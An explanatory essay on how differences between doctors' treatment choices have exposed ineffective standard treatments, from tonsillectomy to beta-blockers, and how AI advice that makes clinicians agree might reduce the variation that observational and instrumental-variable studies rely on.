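# AI advice and the loss of informative variation in clinical practice

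## Why might it matter if doctors stopped disagreeing?

Practice variation means differences between clinicians or regions in how patients with similar conditions are treated. Health researchers have measured it since the 1930s, mostly in the hope of reducing it, because a patient's treatment should not depend on which doctor is on duty. But when doctors treat similar patients differently, comparing the results may show which treatment is better. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that advise clinicians could narrow these differences, and doctors and researchers might then take longer to notice that a standard treatment does not work.

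Researchers' first example of doctors disagreeing was tonsillectomy, the surgical removal of the tonsils. In the 1930s the American Child Health Association reported on 1,000 schoolchildren in New York, 61% of whom had already had the operation by the age of about 11. School doctors examined the rest in three rounds and selected more children for surgery each time. After the third round, according to *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, only 65 of the 1,000 had neither had the operation nor been selected for it. One doctor could judge a child healthy and another could recommend surgery for the same child.

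One of those two doctors was presumably wrong, but finding out which requires comparing how the children fared afterwards. The epidemiologist John Wennberg was able to make that comparison in Vermont around 1970. Mahar reports in *Braveheart*, a magazine profile of Wennberg, that 70% of children in the town of Stowe had lost their tonsils by the age of 15, against 20% in neighbouring Waterbury. Dartmouth (2014), quoting a *New York Times* article about his work, adds that the children of the two towns were equally healthy before and after the operation. If the surgery did most children much good, Stowe's children should have been healthier afterwards.

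This is a newspaper's summary of a rough comparison, which could easily miss a benefit to the few children with severe disease. Trial results are consistent with such a benefit. *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (Van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1963 trial that found surgery effective for recurrent throat infections, and two trials from early this century that found no major benefit, at higher cost, in children with milder illness. Many children in Stowe probably had an operation they did not need, and one reason to suspect this was that most children in Waterbury had gone without it.

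### Faulty differences and useful ones

Some practice variation is part of good care, because patients differ in what they need and want. In *The Dartmouth Atlas of Children’s Health Care in Northern New England*, Goodman, Morden and colleagues define unwarranted variation as variation that neither patients' needs nor their preferences explain.

Informative variation, by contrast, is practice variation unrelated enough to patients' prognosis (how they would probably do anyway) that comparing their outcomes reveals a treatment's effect. If surgeons operate only on the sickest children, the treated and untreated groups differ before surgery, and comparing them is misleading. If one town's surgeons operate more than the next town's simply because they prefer to, the comparison is much fairer. The most informative variation is therefore often the kind no patient would want to be subject to, but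 not all unwarranted variation is informative. If a hospital operates more often and also nurses its patients badly, comparing its outcomes with those of other hospitals reveals little about the surgery.

A natural experiment occurs when something unrelated to prognosis determines who gets a treatment. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, describe one in which patients had to change doctors because their own had retired or moved away. A doctor's retirement has little to do with any one patient's health, so a change in care afterwards probably reflects the new doctor. Primary care spending rose for patients who switched to a doctor who spent more on primary care.

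Comparisons of this kind seldom settle a question, but randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, do so more often. A medical reversal is a finding, usually from such a trial, that an established practice is no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. The trials of tonsillectomy in milder cases come close to a reversal.

Doctors also need a justification for assigning patients' treatments at random. In 1987 the philosopher Benjamin Freedman offered one that he called clinical equipoise, meaning unresolved disagreement in the expert community about which of two treatments is better. On his account, a doctor who firmly favours one treatment may still enrol patients in a trial, provided that competent colleagues favour the other. Disagreement between doctors therefore helps to make trials ethically acceptable, as well as supplying comparisons.

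### From Glover to Wennberg

Before anyone had studied tonsil treatment systematically, London County Council (1925) reported that its doctors were referring more schoolchildren for treatment of tonsils and adenoids. Changes in the children's ages explained only a quarter of the increase. In 1938 the British physician J. Alison Glover compared operation rates between districts and found differences that illness could not explain, which he attributed to medical opinion. Van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on the subject and found gaps of more than tenfold only in the earliest publications, starting with Glover's.

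Few researchers followed him until Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn published *Small area variations in health care delivery* (1973), which drew on health records for the whole population of Vermont. In his preface to the atlas by Goodman and colleagues, Wennberg estimated that more than 60% of children in Morrisville lost their tonsils by the age of 15, compared with less than 20% in some other communities. He and Gittelsohn took such gaps as a sign of considerable uncertainty about what the services achieved. They did not claim to know which rate was right, and wrote that too much care was presumably as likely as too little. According to Mahar, medical journals sent them form rejections, and they turned to *Science* as a last resort.

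Wennberg then showed the figures to Vermont's doctors. Opinion in Morrisville changed quickly, and the town's tonsillectomy rate became one of the lowest in the state. This illustrates how variation can change practice, because Morrisville's doctors were persuaded by the contrast with nearby towns that operated less often. If every town in Vermont had operated at Morrisville's rate, Wennberg would have had no such contrast to show them.

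The agreement did not last, or at least did not spread. Wennberg's colleagues looked again about forty years later and found that children in Lebanon, New Hampshire, were 2.7 times as likely to have a tonsillectomy as children in Burlington, Vermont. *Attributing practice variation by its sources* summarizes other research that found unwarranted variation between hospitals, small regions and individual doctors of similar expertise.

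### The case for less variation

Most people who study practice variation want less of it, with good reason. Wennberg (2011), in *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice*, divides care into three categories. Effective care consists of treatments whose benefits far outweigh their risks. The right rate is 100% of the patients in need, so variation generally means that some of them go without. Nobody learns much from withholding a treatment already supported by good evidence. In preference-sensitive care, the choice depends on how a patient weighs benefits against harms, and the right rate is whatever well-informed patients would choose. Supply-sensitive care consists of services that patients receive more of where there are more beds, scanners or specialists, often with little evidence that more is better.

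Getting this wrong can harm patients and waste money. Wennberg counted three deaths after tonsillectomy in Vermont and Maine over a few years, and projected that operating nationwide at the high rate would cost nearly $1 billion in 1975 dollars, against less than $200 million at the low rate. Currie and colleagues review a study of elderly heart attack patients that identifies "cowboys", doctors who treat more aggressively than guidelines recommend. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of cowboys raised annual spending by 13%, with no associated change in survival.

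Prejudice may also account for some of the differences. *Cultural Biases and Clinical Variation* (Gasulla, Sarría-Santamera and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 617,222 women in Spain to compare how often doctors in 25 geographical groups diagnosed various conditions. Diagnoses of psychiatric and women's conditions varied more from place to place than diagnoses of common illnesses with established protocols, and the gap remained after adjusting for age, income and town size. The researchers suspect cultural taboos and gender bias, though their study design cannot establish the cause.

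There is also evidence that learning from better performers saves lives. Managed Care's *9 Ways To Reduce Unwarranted Variation* describes a group of hospitals that shared their results for coronary bypass surgery, trained staff in quality improvement and sent teams to visit one another. Deaths fell by 24%, though that figure compares earlier years with later ones, so other improvements in surgery could account for part of the fall. Staff could learn from the visits only because the hospitals did things differently.

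By the 1970s, defenders of variation argued that differences are inevitable where the profession is uncertain. Wennberg replied that this explained the past but "cannot justify the future". He had called tonsillectomy a "large-scale, uncontrolled surgical experiment", and he objected partly because the experiment was so poor. In a 2004 article in *Health Affairs*, he urged academic medical centres and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to evaluate everyday practices systematically. He wanted to reduce arbitrary differences and test treatments at the same time, and a health system that did both would lose little by giving up the old variation.

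Doctors can agree on too much treatment as easily as on the right amount. A published reply to *Time to tackle unwarranted variations in practice* pointed to prostate surgery and caesarean sections, where differences between areas had narrowed while rates rose, and warned that this might be widespread overuse. Doctors also can't always tell which treatments are effective, and many surgeons in the 1930s would have counted tonsillectomy among them.

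### Two ways for AI to produce agreement

Five decades of standardization have not removed unwarranted variation. In a review article, Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) describe the hope that AI would remove it. Software should treat identical cases identically, and clinicians who had help from AI had done better on average in randomized trials.

Whether such a fix would destroy useful information depends on why the doctors disagreed. Currie and colleagues set out a simple model. Each patient is either high-risk, and better off with an intensive treatment such as surgery, or low-risk, and better off without it. The doctor cannot see which. She sees a noisy signal that averages +1 for high-risk patients and −1 for low-risk ones, and the noise shrinks as her diagnostic skill, γ, grows. She chooses the intensive treatment when the signal reaches a threshold:

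τ* = b / γ², where b = ½ [ln(Δ_L / Δ_H) + ln(p_L / p_H)]

Here p_H and p_L are the shares of high-risk and low-risk patients she expects to see. Δ_H and Δ_L are what she gains by choosing correctly for each type, including the medical benefit to the patient and other motives such as payment.

In a hypothetical example, two doctors have γ = 1 and agree about the gains, with Δ_L = Δ_H. One expects 30% of patients to be high-risk and the other expects 70%, so their thresholds are about +0.42 and −0.42. If both read the same signal, they disagree about roughly one patient in five. If their skill doubles and their beliefs stay the same, the thresholds move to about +0.11 and −0.11, and they disagree about one patient in forty.

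An AI tool that reads scans more accurately would work this way, by raising γ. Patients would benefit, and most of the differences that disappeared would have been mistakes. A tool could instead give both doctors the same beliefs about patients and treatments. If they had equal skill and saw the same signal, their disagreement would then fall to zero whether or not those beliefs were correct. Better diagnosis doesn't protect patients from every shared error. If everyone overestimates Δ_H and the operation in fact helps nobody, more skilful doctors will select patients for it more accurately, but those patients still won't benefit.

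### The argument as a chain

The worry about AI advice rests on the second kind of agreement. It is a forecast, and it needs six separate claims to hold.

1. Many clinicians come to use a small number of AI tools. Hospitals might instead buy a wide range of systems, or adapt them until they no longer resemble each other.
2. The advice follows current consensus. Tools could disagree with one another, or could report that the evidence is weak. Where they do follow consensus they may inherit its faults, and Gasulla and colleagues warn that AI tools could embed the biases already present in diagnosis.
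3. Clinicians follow the advice. They may override it, or consult it only when they already agree.
4. Differences in treatment shrink as a result. Currie and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors' treatment styles explain roughly a third of regional differences in older Americans' use of care, so much of the variation may lie beyond the reach of advice to doctors.
5. Observational evidence and doubt shrink too. The differences that survive might still be enough for researchers to work with, and doubt can come from laboratories or from patients.
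6. Fewer mistaken practices get tested. Funders could commission trials of standard treatments whether or not doctors disagree about them.

Any one of these six claims could be false even if the others are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. The 80% figure is only an illustration, and each claim can be true to a degree, in some specialties and not in others. Evidence for one claim, such as proof that doctors take an AI's advice, provides little information about the other five.

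The history of tonsillectomy only partly supports the later steps of this argument. Guidelines for the operation became stricter over several decades, much as AI advice might tighten practice now, yet van Munster and colleagues found no evidence that better indications had reduced the variation. AI could reduce it more, because a recommendation that appears on the screen during a consultation is harder to ignore than written guidance. Still, the tonsillectomy record is a reason not to assume that doctors who receive the same advice will practise in the same way.

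The same history also shows how a routine practice can escape scrutiny. In *'A Wicked Operation'?*, Dwyer-Hemmings (2018) describes a three-year-old who died under anaesthetic in Brighton in 1936, during a tonsillectomy that doctors had recommended for a "cold and temperature". At the inquest, the coroner, the surgeon and the child's father did not question the decision to operate. Dwyer-Hemmings attributes this to how common the operation had become; more than 80,000 British schoolchildren had it in 1927.

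Yet British practice varied widely in those years. Glover was about to publish the differences between districts, and the London surgeon T. B. Layton had been writing against the operation since 1914. The first randomized trial came in 1963, 25 years after Glover's paper. In the meantime, opposition to the operation grew stronger largely because of fear of polio, which epidemiologists had linked to recent tonsil surgery. Variation gave researchers reason to doubt the operation long before anyone acted on that doubt, so preserving variation would not guarantee that mistaken treatments get tested.

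## How have standard treatments been found not to work?

Tonsillectomy went untested for decades after doctors first had reason to doubt it. Whether that is typical depends on how often trials overturn standard treatments and why people run them. Researchers have counted reversals fairly carefully but have paid much less attention to why the trials were run. The reasons matter more here, because AI advice that made doctors agree would do less damage if most doubts come from something other than disagreement between doctors.

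### Counting reversals

The largest count comes from Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. They went through 7,036 original articles in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017, and found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice. They set aside 1,373 trials of novel practices, which doctors used only in research. Of the remaining 1,644, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results and 415 looked like reversals. They then dropped 19 cases in which a systematic review, which assesses all the trials on a question together, contradicted the trial. That left 396 reversals, or 13% of the 3,017 trials.

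Standard treatments have been found not to work in most areas of medicine. Guidelines recommended tight stockings for stroke patients to prevent blood clots in the legs, until a trial found clots in 10% of patients with the stockings and 10.5% of those without. The stockings also caused more adverse events. In another trial, people on a weight-loss programme lost 3.5 kg over two years with a wearable fitness device and 5.9 kg without one.

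The 13% is a share of all 3,017 trials, including those of novel treatments, which by definition could not produce a reversal. Among trials of established practices, the share was 24%. Neither figure measures how much of established medicine doesn't work, because researchers don't choose practices for testing at random. They are unlikely to run a trial of insulin for type 1 diabetes and more likely to test a treatment they already doubt, which probably raises the 24%. But a useless practice that everyone trusts may never be tested, and then it isn't counted.

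The share also depends on which journals are reviewed. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* cites an earlier review of one general medical journal from 2001 to 2010. In that review, 27% of original articles re-examined an established practice, and 40% of those found evidence of reversal. Two reviews with similar methods gave 24% and 40%, so neither figure is a good guide to medicine as a whole.

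Some entries on the list are also weaker than the word "reversal" suggests. One trial offered women annual mammograms from about the age of 40 and compared them with women who had usual care. The risk of dying from breast cancer was 17% lower in the group offered mammograms, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 34% lower to 4% higher. Herrera-Perez and colleagues count this as a reversal because the result was not statistically significant. The trial failed to prove a benefit, but a worthwhile benefit remains possible. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals on the list and were inconclusive for 109. The other 78 had no review.

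Herrera-Perez and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. The three journals they reviewed are prestigious, and editors' choices about what to publish could have affected the list. They accepted the trial investigators' own view of whether a result was negative, and did not assess the quality of the systematic reviews. They counted a practice as established if guidelines endorsed it or if they could document any use outside research, so some of the 396 were never widespread. Other reviewers might classify some of the trials differently. The total counts trials, so a practice can appear more than once.

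Cancer medicine has a lower rate of reversals. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, used a similar method on three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals in 1,542 randomized trials, or 4%. Only 495 of those trials tested an established practice, so the comparable share is about 13%. Haslam and colleagues take the low percentage as a sign that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them, but it can't support that conclusion because it leaves out practices that nobody has tested.

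In Haslam and colleagues' review, the median reversed practice had been in use for at least nine years before the trial that overturned it, with a range of one to fifty years. Mistaken practices in general probably last longer, because the review measured from the earliest use it could document and could include only practices that someone eventually tested.

Both reviews also recorded who paid for the studies. Of the 396 reversals in the general journals, 63.9% had only non-industry funding and 9.1% had only industry funding. In oncology, companies helped to fund 41% of the reversal trials with known funding, compared with 78% of all randomized cancer trials. This would be consistent with companies preferring to test new products rather than ones already on sale. Expensive drugs are an exception. Industry funded nine of the eleven reversals of targeted cancer drugs, perhaps because few others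 could afford to. For most other treatments, doubts lead to a trial only if a public body or a charity agrees to pay for it.

### What prompted the trials?

Neither review recorded why researchers ran each trial, so the reasons have to come from the histories of individual trials. The best-known history concerns drugs for irregular heartbeat.

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, and these patients are at greater risk of sudden death. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, and doctors hoped this would save lives. But it was unclear whether suppression prolonged survival, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study*, Veeva's copy of the registry entry for the pilot, reports that no earlier trial had found a significant effect on deaths. Those trials might have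 used the wrong drugs, chosen the wrong patients or enrolled too few people, or the treatment might not have worked. In 1981–82, the planners thought a full trial premature but the problem large enough to justify a pilot. The full trial, CAST, began enrolling in 1987.

Its design favoured the drugs. Patients first tried a drug openly, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. The investigators immediately stopped testing these two drugs, and later stopped testing a third, moricizine, because of excess deaths among patients taking it.

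Cardiologists did disagree about how to treat patients like those in CAST. In one American survey, with a response rate of about a quarter, roughly half of respondents gave such patients anti-arrhythmic drugs of some kind. But the planners' stated reasons for the trial were an unanswered question about survival and the scale of the problem, and both would have applied even if every cardiologist had prescribed the drugs. This isn't enough to conclude that agreement is harmless.

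The James Lind Library, a collection on the history of fair tests of treatments, attributes part of the delay in discovering the drugs' lethal effects to publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to go unpublished, and part to therapeutic fashion. Around 1980, the fashion in cardiology was for beta-blockers, a different class of drug.

Doctors prescribed hormone therapy to women after menopause for hot flashes and other symptoms, and many came to think that it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that American prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. A 1998 pooled analysis of the observational studies found that the risk of coronary heart disease was about 30% lower among women who took estrogen and 34% lower among those who took estrogen with progestin.

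Those studies relied on practice variation, comparing women who took hormones with women who did not, but the variation was not informative. In 1993 an expert committee reviewed the plans for a large trial, the Women's Health Initiative, and warned in its report, the National Academies' *Clinical Trial*, that doctors might be prescribing hormones to women who were healthier to begin with. The committee still thought the hormone trial would probably end early because of evidence that the treatment protected the heart, leaving too little time to measure any effect on breast cancer.

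The part of the trial that tested combined hormones did end early, in 2002, but for the opposite reason. Women on the hormones had a 29% higher rate of coronary heart disease and a 41% higher rate of stroke than women on placebo. This result overturned the use of combined hormones to prevent heart disease, but it does not apply to every use of hormones. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, the trial of estrogen alone continued until 2004 and found no significant increase in coronary disease, and later analyses suggested that the risks may differ for women closer to menopause.

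The immediate prompt for the hormone trial was a funder's programme, which paid to test a hypothesis drawn from observational evidence. NHLBI's *Background and Overview* traces the programme to Bernadine Healy, then director of the National Institutes of Health, who launched it in April 1991 amid growing interest in research on women's health. The programme also tested a low-fat diet and vitamin supplements, and its expected cost, including a companion observational study, was about $586 million. The 1993 committee debated at length whether assigning women to hormones at random was ethical, and decided that the trial was defensible by a standard close to Freedman's clinical equipoise.

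An observational study may have had a more direct role in the case of the pulmonary artery catheter, a tube that doctors thread through the heart to measure pressures and blood flow. Hospitals widely adopted it after its introduction in the 1970s. In 1996, Alfred Connors and his colleagues reported that critically ill patients who received a catheter were more likely to die than similar patients who did not. The ESCAPE trial of 2005, which Herrera-Perez and colleagues list as a reversal, compared the catheter with clinical assessment alone in patients with heart failure. Over six months, patients in the catheter group averaged 133 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 135 in the other group. Adverse events affected 21.9% of the catheter group and 11.5% of the other group.

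Connors could make his comparison only because doctors differed in which patients they used the catheter on. Of the cases here, this one best fits the argument for informative variation, although the fact that the trial came after his study does not prove that the study led to it.

Observational comparisons have also helped spread practices that trials later failed to support. In coronary bypass surgery, surgeons traditionally stop the heart and use a pump to circulate the blood. Some worried that clamping the aorta to do this might cause strokes, so they operated on the beating heart instead. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that observational studies in the 1990s linked the beating-heart method to better early results and helped make it popular again. In a trial of 2,203 patients, the risk of death within five years was 28% higher with the beating-heart method than with the pump. A larger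 trial, of 4,752 patients, found almost no difference between the two methods in a combined measure of deaths and serious complications.

Researchers ran other trials because a treatment was common and costly. By one estimate, surgeons in the United States were trimming torn knee cartilage in more than 465,000 patients a year, with little firm evidence that it helped. Herrera-Perez and colleagues give this as the reason for the METEOR trial, which compared the operation with physical therapy in patients who also had osteoarthritis. Physical function after six months did not differ significantly between the groups. Some clinicians were already referring such patients to surgeons and others to physical therapists, which probably made the trial easier to run, even if it was not the reason for it.

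### Beta-blockers and a change of context

Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, became a routine and often indefinite prescription after a heart attack. Cardiologists now also reopen blocked arteries, and patients leave hospital with statins and other protective drugs. *Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes the recent trials as designed to re-evaluate beta-blockers in contemporary care. Changes in other treatment therefore prompted the trials, and the old advice may well have been right for patients at the time.

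The beta-blocker case counts against a simple version of the worry about AI advice. Guidelines recommended the drugs and doctors prescribed them routinely, yet researchers still came to doubt them and recruited patients for trials. Jernberg (2026) reports in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* that nearly half of the eligible patients joined REDUCE-AMI, the first of the large trials. He was the trial's senior author.

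The REDUCE-AMI trial, published in 2024, enrolled patients with a preserved ejection fraction, which means the heart's main pumping chamber still expelled at least 50% of its blood with each beat. Beta-blockers did not reduce their risk of death or another heart attack. Two larger trials followed in 2025 and also included patients with ejection fractions between 40% and 50%. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* reports that their results differed. In REBOOT, with 8,438 patients in Spain and Italy, the rate of death, heart attack or hospital admission for heart failure was practically the same with and without the drugs. In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, with 5,574 patients in Denmark and Norway, 14.2% of patients on beta-blockers had one of the events counted in that trial, compared with 16.3% of the others.

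Unlike the other study, BETAMI-DANBLOCK also counted strokes, dangerous heart rhythms and unplanned procedures to reopen arteries. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* suggests that this broader measure may have contributed to the benefit. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* points instead to differences between the patients. More of those in BETAMI-DANBLOCK had a mildly reduced ejection fraction, and fewer were taking the other protective drugs.

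Analyses that pooled individual patients' data from several trials support part of the second explanation. Jernberg reports that beta-blockers reduced deaths, heart attacks and admissions for heart failure among patients with ejection fractions of 40% to 49%, but showed no benefit for any outcome or subgroup among those at 50% or above. He argues that guidelines should stop recommending routine use in this latter group. American guidelines published in 2025 acknowledged REDUCE-AMI but kept their recommendation. Critics point out that patients and doctors in these trials knew who was taking the drug, and that many patients did not keep to their assigned treatment. Jernberg replies that this knowledge is unlikely to have affected the main outcomes, and that analyses of patients who kept to their treatment gave consistent results. He is defending his own trial, but the pooled analysis also includes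 trials run by other groups.

### How often was variation the trigger?

According to these accounts, none of the six trials or groups of trials began because someone noticed regions or doctors treating similar patients differently. The catheter trials come closest, because of Connors's study.

These six cases are weak evidence about reversals in general. They are prominent examples rather than a random sample, and they leave out operations such as prostate surgery and carotid endarterectomy (removing fatty deposits from a neck artery), where studies in Wennberg's tradition are most likely to have prompted a trial. Even in a random sample of six, finding no reversal triggered by variation would be compatible with variation triggering as many as 39% of reversals. The published reasons for a trial may also be incomplete. An investigator who first doubted a treatment because a colleague did things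 differently might mention only its cost in a grant application.

Nobody appears to have systematically studied what prompts reversal trials. Such a study would be feasible, because Herrera-Perez and colleagues published their full list. Researchers could sample it at random, read the protocols and funding applications, and interview the investigators. They would need to do the same for trials that vindicated an established practice, to learn whether doubts that began with variation were right more often than other doubts.

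Variation in practice contributed more to the evidence that preceded the trials than to the decisions to run them. The observational studies of hormones, beating-heart surgery and the catheter all compared patients whom doctors had treated differently. In the studies of hormones and beating-heart surgery, the treatments looked better than they did in later trials. The observational evidence on the catheter raised a doubt that the ESCAPE trial partly supported, since it found no benefit but did not confirm the extra deaths.

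## How do differences between doctors reveal what a treatment does?

How much researchers can trust a comparison of treated and untreated patients depends on why some got the treatment and others did not. They can adjust for those reasons using whatever the medical records contain, or they can look for patients whose treatment depended on something unrelated to their health, such as which doctor they happened to see.

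### Comparing similar patients

Suppose a drug has no effect. Half of the patients are robust, with a 2% risk of dying within a year, and half are frail, with a 4% risk. Doctors worry about side effects, so they prescribe the drug to 70% of robust patients and only 30% of frail ones. Among those who take it, 2.6% die, compared with 3.4% of those who don't, so the drug appears to cut deaths by about a quarter.

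Frailty is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome. If the records show who is frail, researchers can compare treated and untreated patients separately among the frail and the robust, and the drug's apparent benefit disappears.

Real patients differ in dozens of ways, and few pairs match on all of them. Researchers therefore often reduce the recorded characteristics, x, to a single number called the propensity, e(x), which is the probability that a patient with those characteristics receives the treatment. In the example it is 0.7 for robust patients and 0.3 for frail ones. Researchers estimate the propensity with a statistical model, then match each treated patient to an untreated one with a similar propensity. Alternatively, they weight the patients, counting each treated patient 1/e(x) times and each untreated patient 1/(1 − e(x)) times, so that both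 groups resemble the whole population.

All this assumes that no confounder is missing from the records. If frailty were missing, adding a million patients would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea* that nobody can verify this assumption from the records. Researchers can at least calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to overturn their result.

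Adjustment also requires overlap, or positivity, which means that every kind of patient studied must have a real chance of getting the treatment and a real chance of going without it, so e(x) must be strictly between 0 and 1. If doctors gave the drug to every robust patient, the records would contain no untreated robust patients for comparison. The drug could then have prevented many deaths among robust patients, or it could have caused most of the deaths behind their 2% death rate. A statistical model could fill the gap using frail patients' results, but only by assuming that the drug works the same way in both groups.

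Having a handful of untreated patients helps less than one might hope. Among n similar patients whose outcomes have variance σ², the variance of the estimated effect is

σ² / [n · e(1 − e)]

The variance of the estimated treatment effect is 4σ²/n when half of the patients get the treatment and about 101σ²/n when 99% do, so researchers would need about 25 times as many patients in the second case for the same precision. Anything that makes doctors' decisions more uniform, including AI advice, pushes e(x), the probability that a patient with characteristics x gets the treatment, towards 0 or 1.

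Researchers can use their data to check for overlap, but not to check the assumption about confounding. Tjandra and colleagues warn that if a well-built model predicts almost perfectly who gets the treatment, there is little overlap.

Adjustment can work well with detailed records. In *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023) tested it on a question that trials had already answered. They studied 18,121 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at one Boston hospital. All received salt solutions into a vein, and 3,559 also received the blood protein albumin. The two groups were quite different, with emergency admissions making up 57.3% of patients on salt solutions alone and 30.7% of those who also got albumin. Trials had found that adding albumin made no difference to deaths on average,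 and the researchers recovered that result as they adjusted for more confounders. But they knew what answer to expect, and an analyst without a trial to check against would find it harder to know when they had adjusted for enough confounders.

Adjusting for a long list of patient characteristics does not guarantee an accurate estimate either. Stukel, Fisher and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of Observational Studies in the Presence of Treatment Selection Bias*, had data on 65 characteristics for each of 122,124 elderly Americans admitted to hospital with a heart attack. They examined whether patients lived longer after cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube to the heart, often as a step towards reopening its arteries. Three kinds of adjustment all gave a death rate about 50% lower with catheterization, whereas trials of routine invasive care had found improvements in survival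 of between 8% and 21%.

Poor overlap was part of the difficulty. The researchers could not match 42,045 of the catheterized patients, who were younger and less ill, because too few similar patients had gone without the procedure. Comparing the matched patients was also misleading. Their predicted risks of death were similar, but 34.6% of those without catheterization died within a year, compared with 19.0% of those who had it. Doctors had probably chosen patients who would do well for reasons that were not recorded. Timing could also have contributed to the gap, since patients counted as treated if they had the procedure within 30 days, and anyone who died on the first day had little chance to get it.

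### Using the doctor's habit

An instrument is a factor that changes who gets the treatment but affects outcomes only through the treatment. With a good one, researchers don't need a complete list of confounders.

The older example in heart care is *Does more intensive treatment of acute myocardial infarction in the elderly reduce mortality?* (McClellan, McNeil and Newhouse, 1994), which studied heart attack patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. It compared patients by how much farther they lived from one type of hospital than from another. This difference in distance strongly predicted how intensively doctors treated them and appeared unrelated to how ill they were. Among patients whose treatment depended on where they lived, more intensive care lowered mortality over one to four years by at most 5 percentage points.

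Stukel and colleagues used the regional catheterization rate in a similar way. Rates ranged from 29% to 82% across regions, while average severity differed little. This method lowered the estimated reduction in deaths from about 50% to 16%, which is within the range found in the trials.

Doctors' prescribing habits can also help reveal what a treatment does. *Preference-Based Instrumental Variable Methods for the Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Brookhart and Schneeweiss, 2007) revisits a 2006 study by the same researchers and their colleagues that compared two types of painkiller. Doctors tended to give the newer type, coxibs, to patients already at risk of stomach bleeding, which could hide any protection the drugs offered. The researchers therefore classified each of 37,842 patients by which type their doctor had prescribed to the previous patient starting either one. They used the most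 recent prescription because marketing and debate were changing doctors' preferences during the study.

If a doctor's previous prescription was for a coxib, the next patient's chance of getting one was 22.8 percentage points higher, and the risk of a serious stomach complication within 60 days was 0.21 percentage points lower. Dividing −0.21 by 0.228 gives −0.92 percentage points, or about one fewer complication per 100 patients on coxibs.

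The division is easier to follow with round numbers. In a hypothetical case, some doctors favour a drug and give it to 65% of their patients, while others give it to 35%. Deaths are 11.2% among patients of the first group of doctors and 10.6% among patients of the second. Out of 1,000 patients on each side, 650 and 350 get the drug, and 112 and 106 die. If nothing else differs, the six extra deaths must have occurred because 300 more patients took the drug:

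effect = (11.2% − 10.6%) / (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.6 / 0.30 = 2 percentage points

The drug causes two extra deaths per 100 patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. Brookhart and Schneeweiss call these people marginal patients. The calculation doesn't measure the drug's effect on patients who would get it from every doctor or from none.

Comparing doctors this way also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 patients on each side, a difference of six deaths could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 42,000 patients on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial in which everyone took the assigned treatment would need about 3,800 on each side to detect the same 2-point effect. If the gap in prescribing shrank from 30 points to 10, as it might if doctors took the same AI advice, the comparison between doctors would need roughly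 nine times as many patients.

### How an instrument can fail

The doctor's prescribing habit must be unrelated to the patients' prognosis. If the doctors who favour the drug see slightly sicker patients, and this accounts for three of the six extra deaths, the true effect is 1 point instead of 2. Dividing by the gap in prescribing magnifies this imbalance, so the same three deaths would produce an error of 3 points if the gap were only 10 points. Zawadzki, Grill and Gillen (2022), in *Frameworks for Estimating Causal Effects in Observational Settings*, make the general point that a weaker instrument is more sensitive to a given violation of its assumptions.

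Brookhart and Schneeweiss found that risk factors were much better balanced between their groups of doctors than between patients on different drugs, though some were still weakly linked to which group a doctor was in. Specialists, for example, may see sicker patients and also prescribe more coxibs. *Physicians' prescribing preferences were a potential instrument for patients' actual prescriptions of antidepressants* reports a similar pattern in British records, where potential confounders were less strongly linked to doctors' earlier prescriptions than to patients' actual prescriptions.

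Even a small difference in patients' risk between regions can cause a large error in the estimated benefit of a treatment. In Stukel and colleagues' data, the average predicted risk of death within a year was 26.1% in the fifth of regions with the least catheterization and 24.6% in the fifth with the most. The catheterization rates were 43% and 65%. Dividing the 1.5-point difference in risk by the 0.22 difference in catheterization rates gives an apparent benefit of nearly 7 percentage points, even if catheterization had no effect. The researchers adjusted for this difference in risk, but they could not have adjusted for an unrecorded difference of the same size.

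A doctor's habit must also affect patients only through the treatment being studied. McClellan and colleagues found that the whole survival gain in their study arose on the first day in hospital, and they attributed it to something other than the invasive procedures. Patients who lived nearer to a certain type of hospital apparently got other kinds of care there too.

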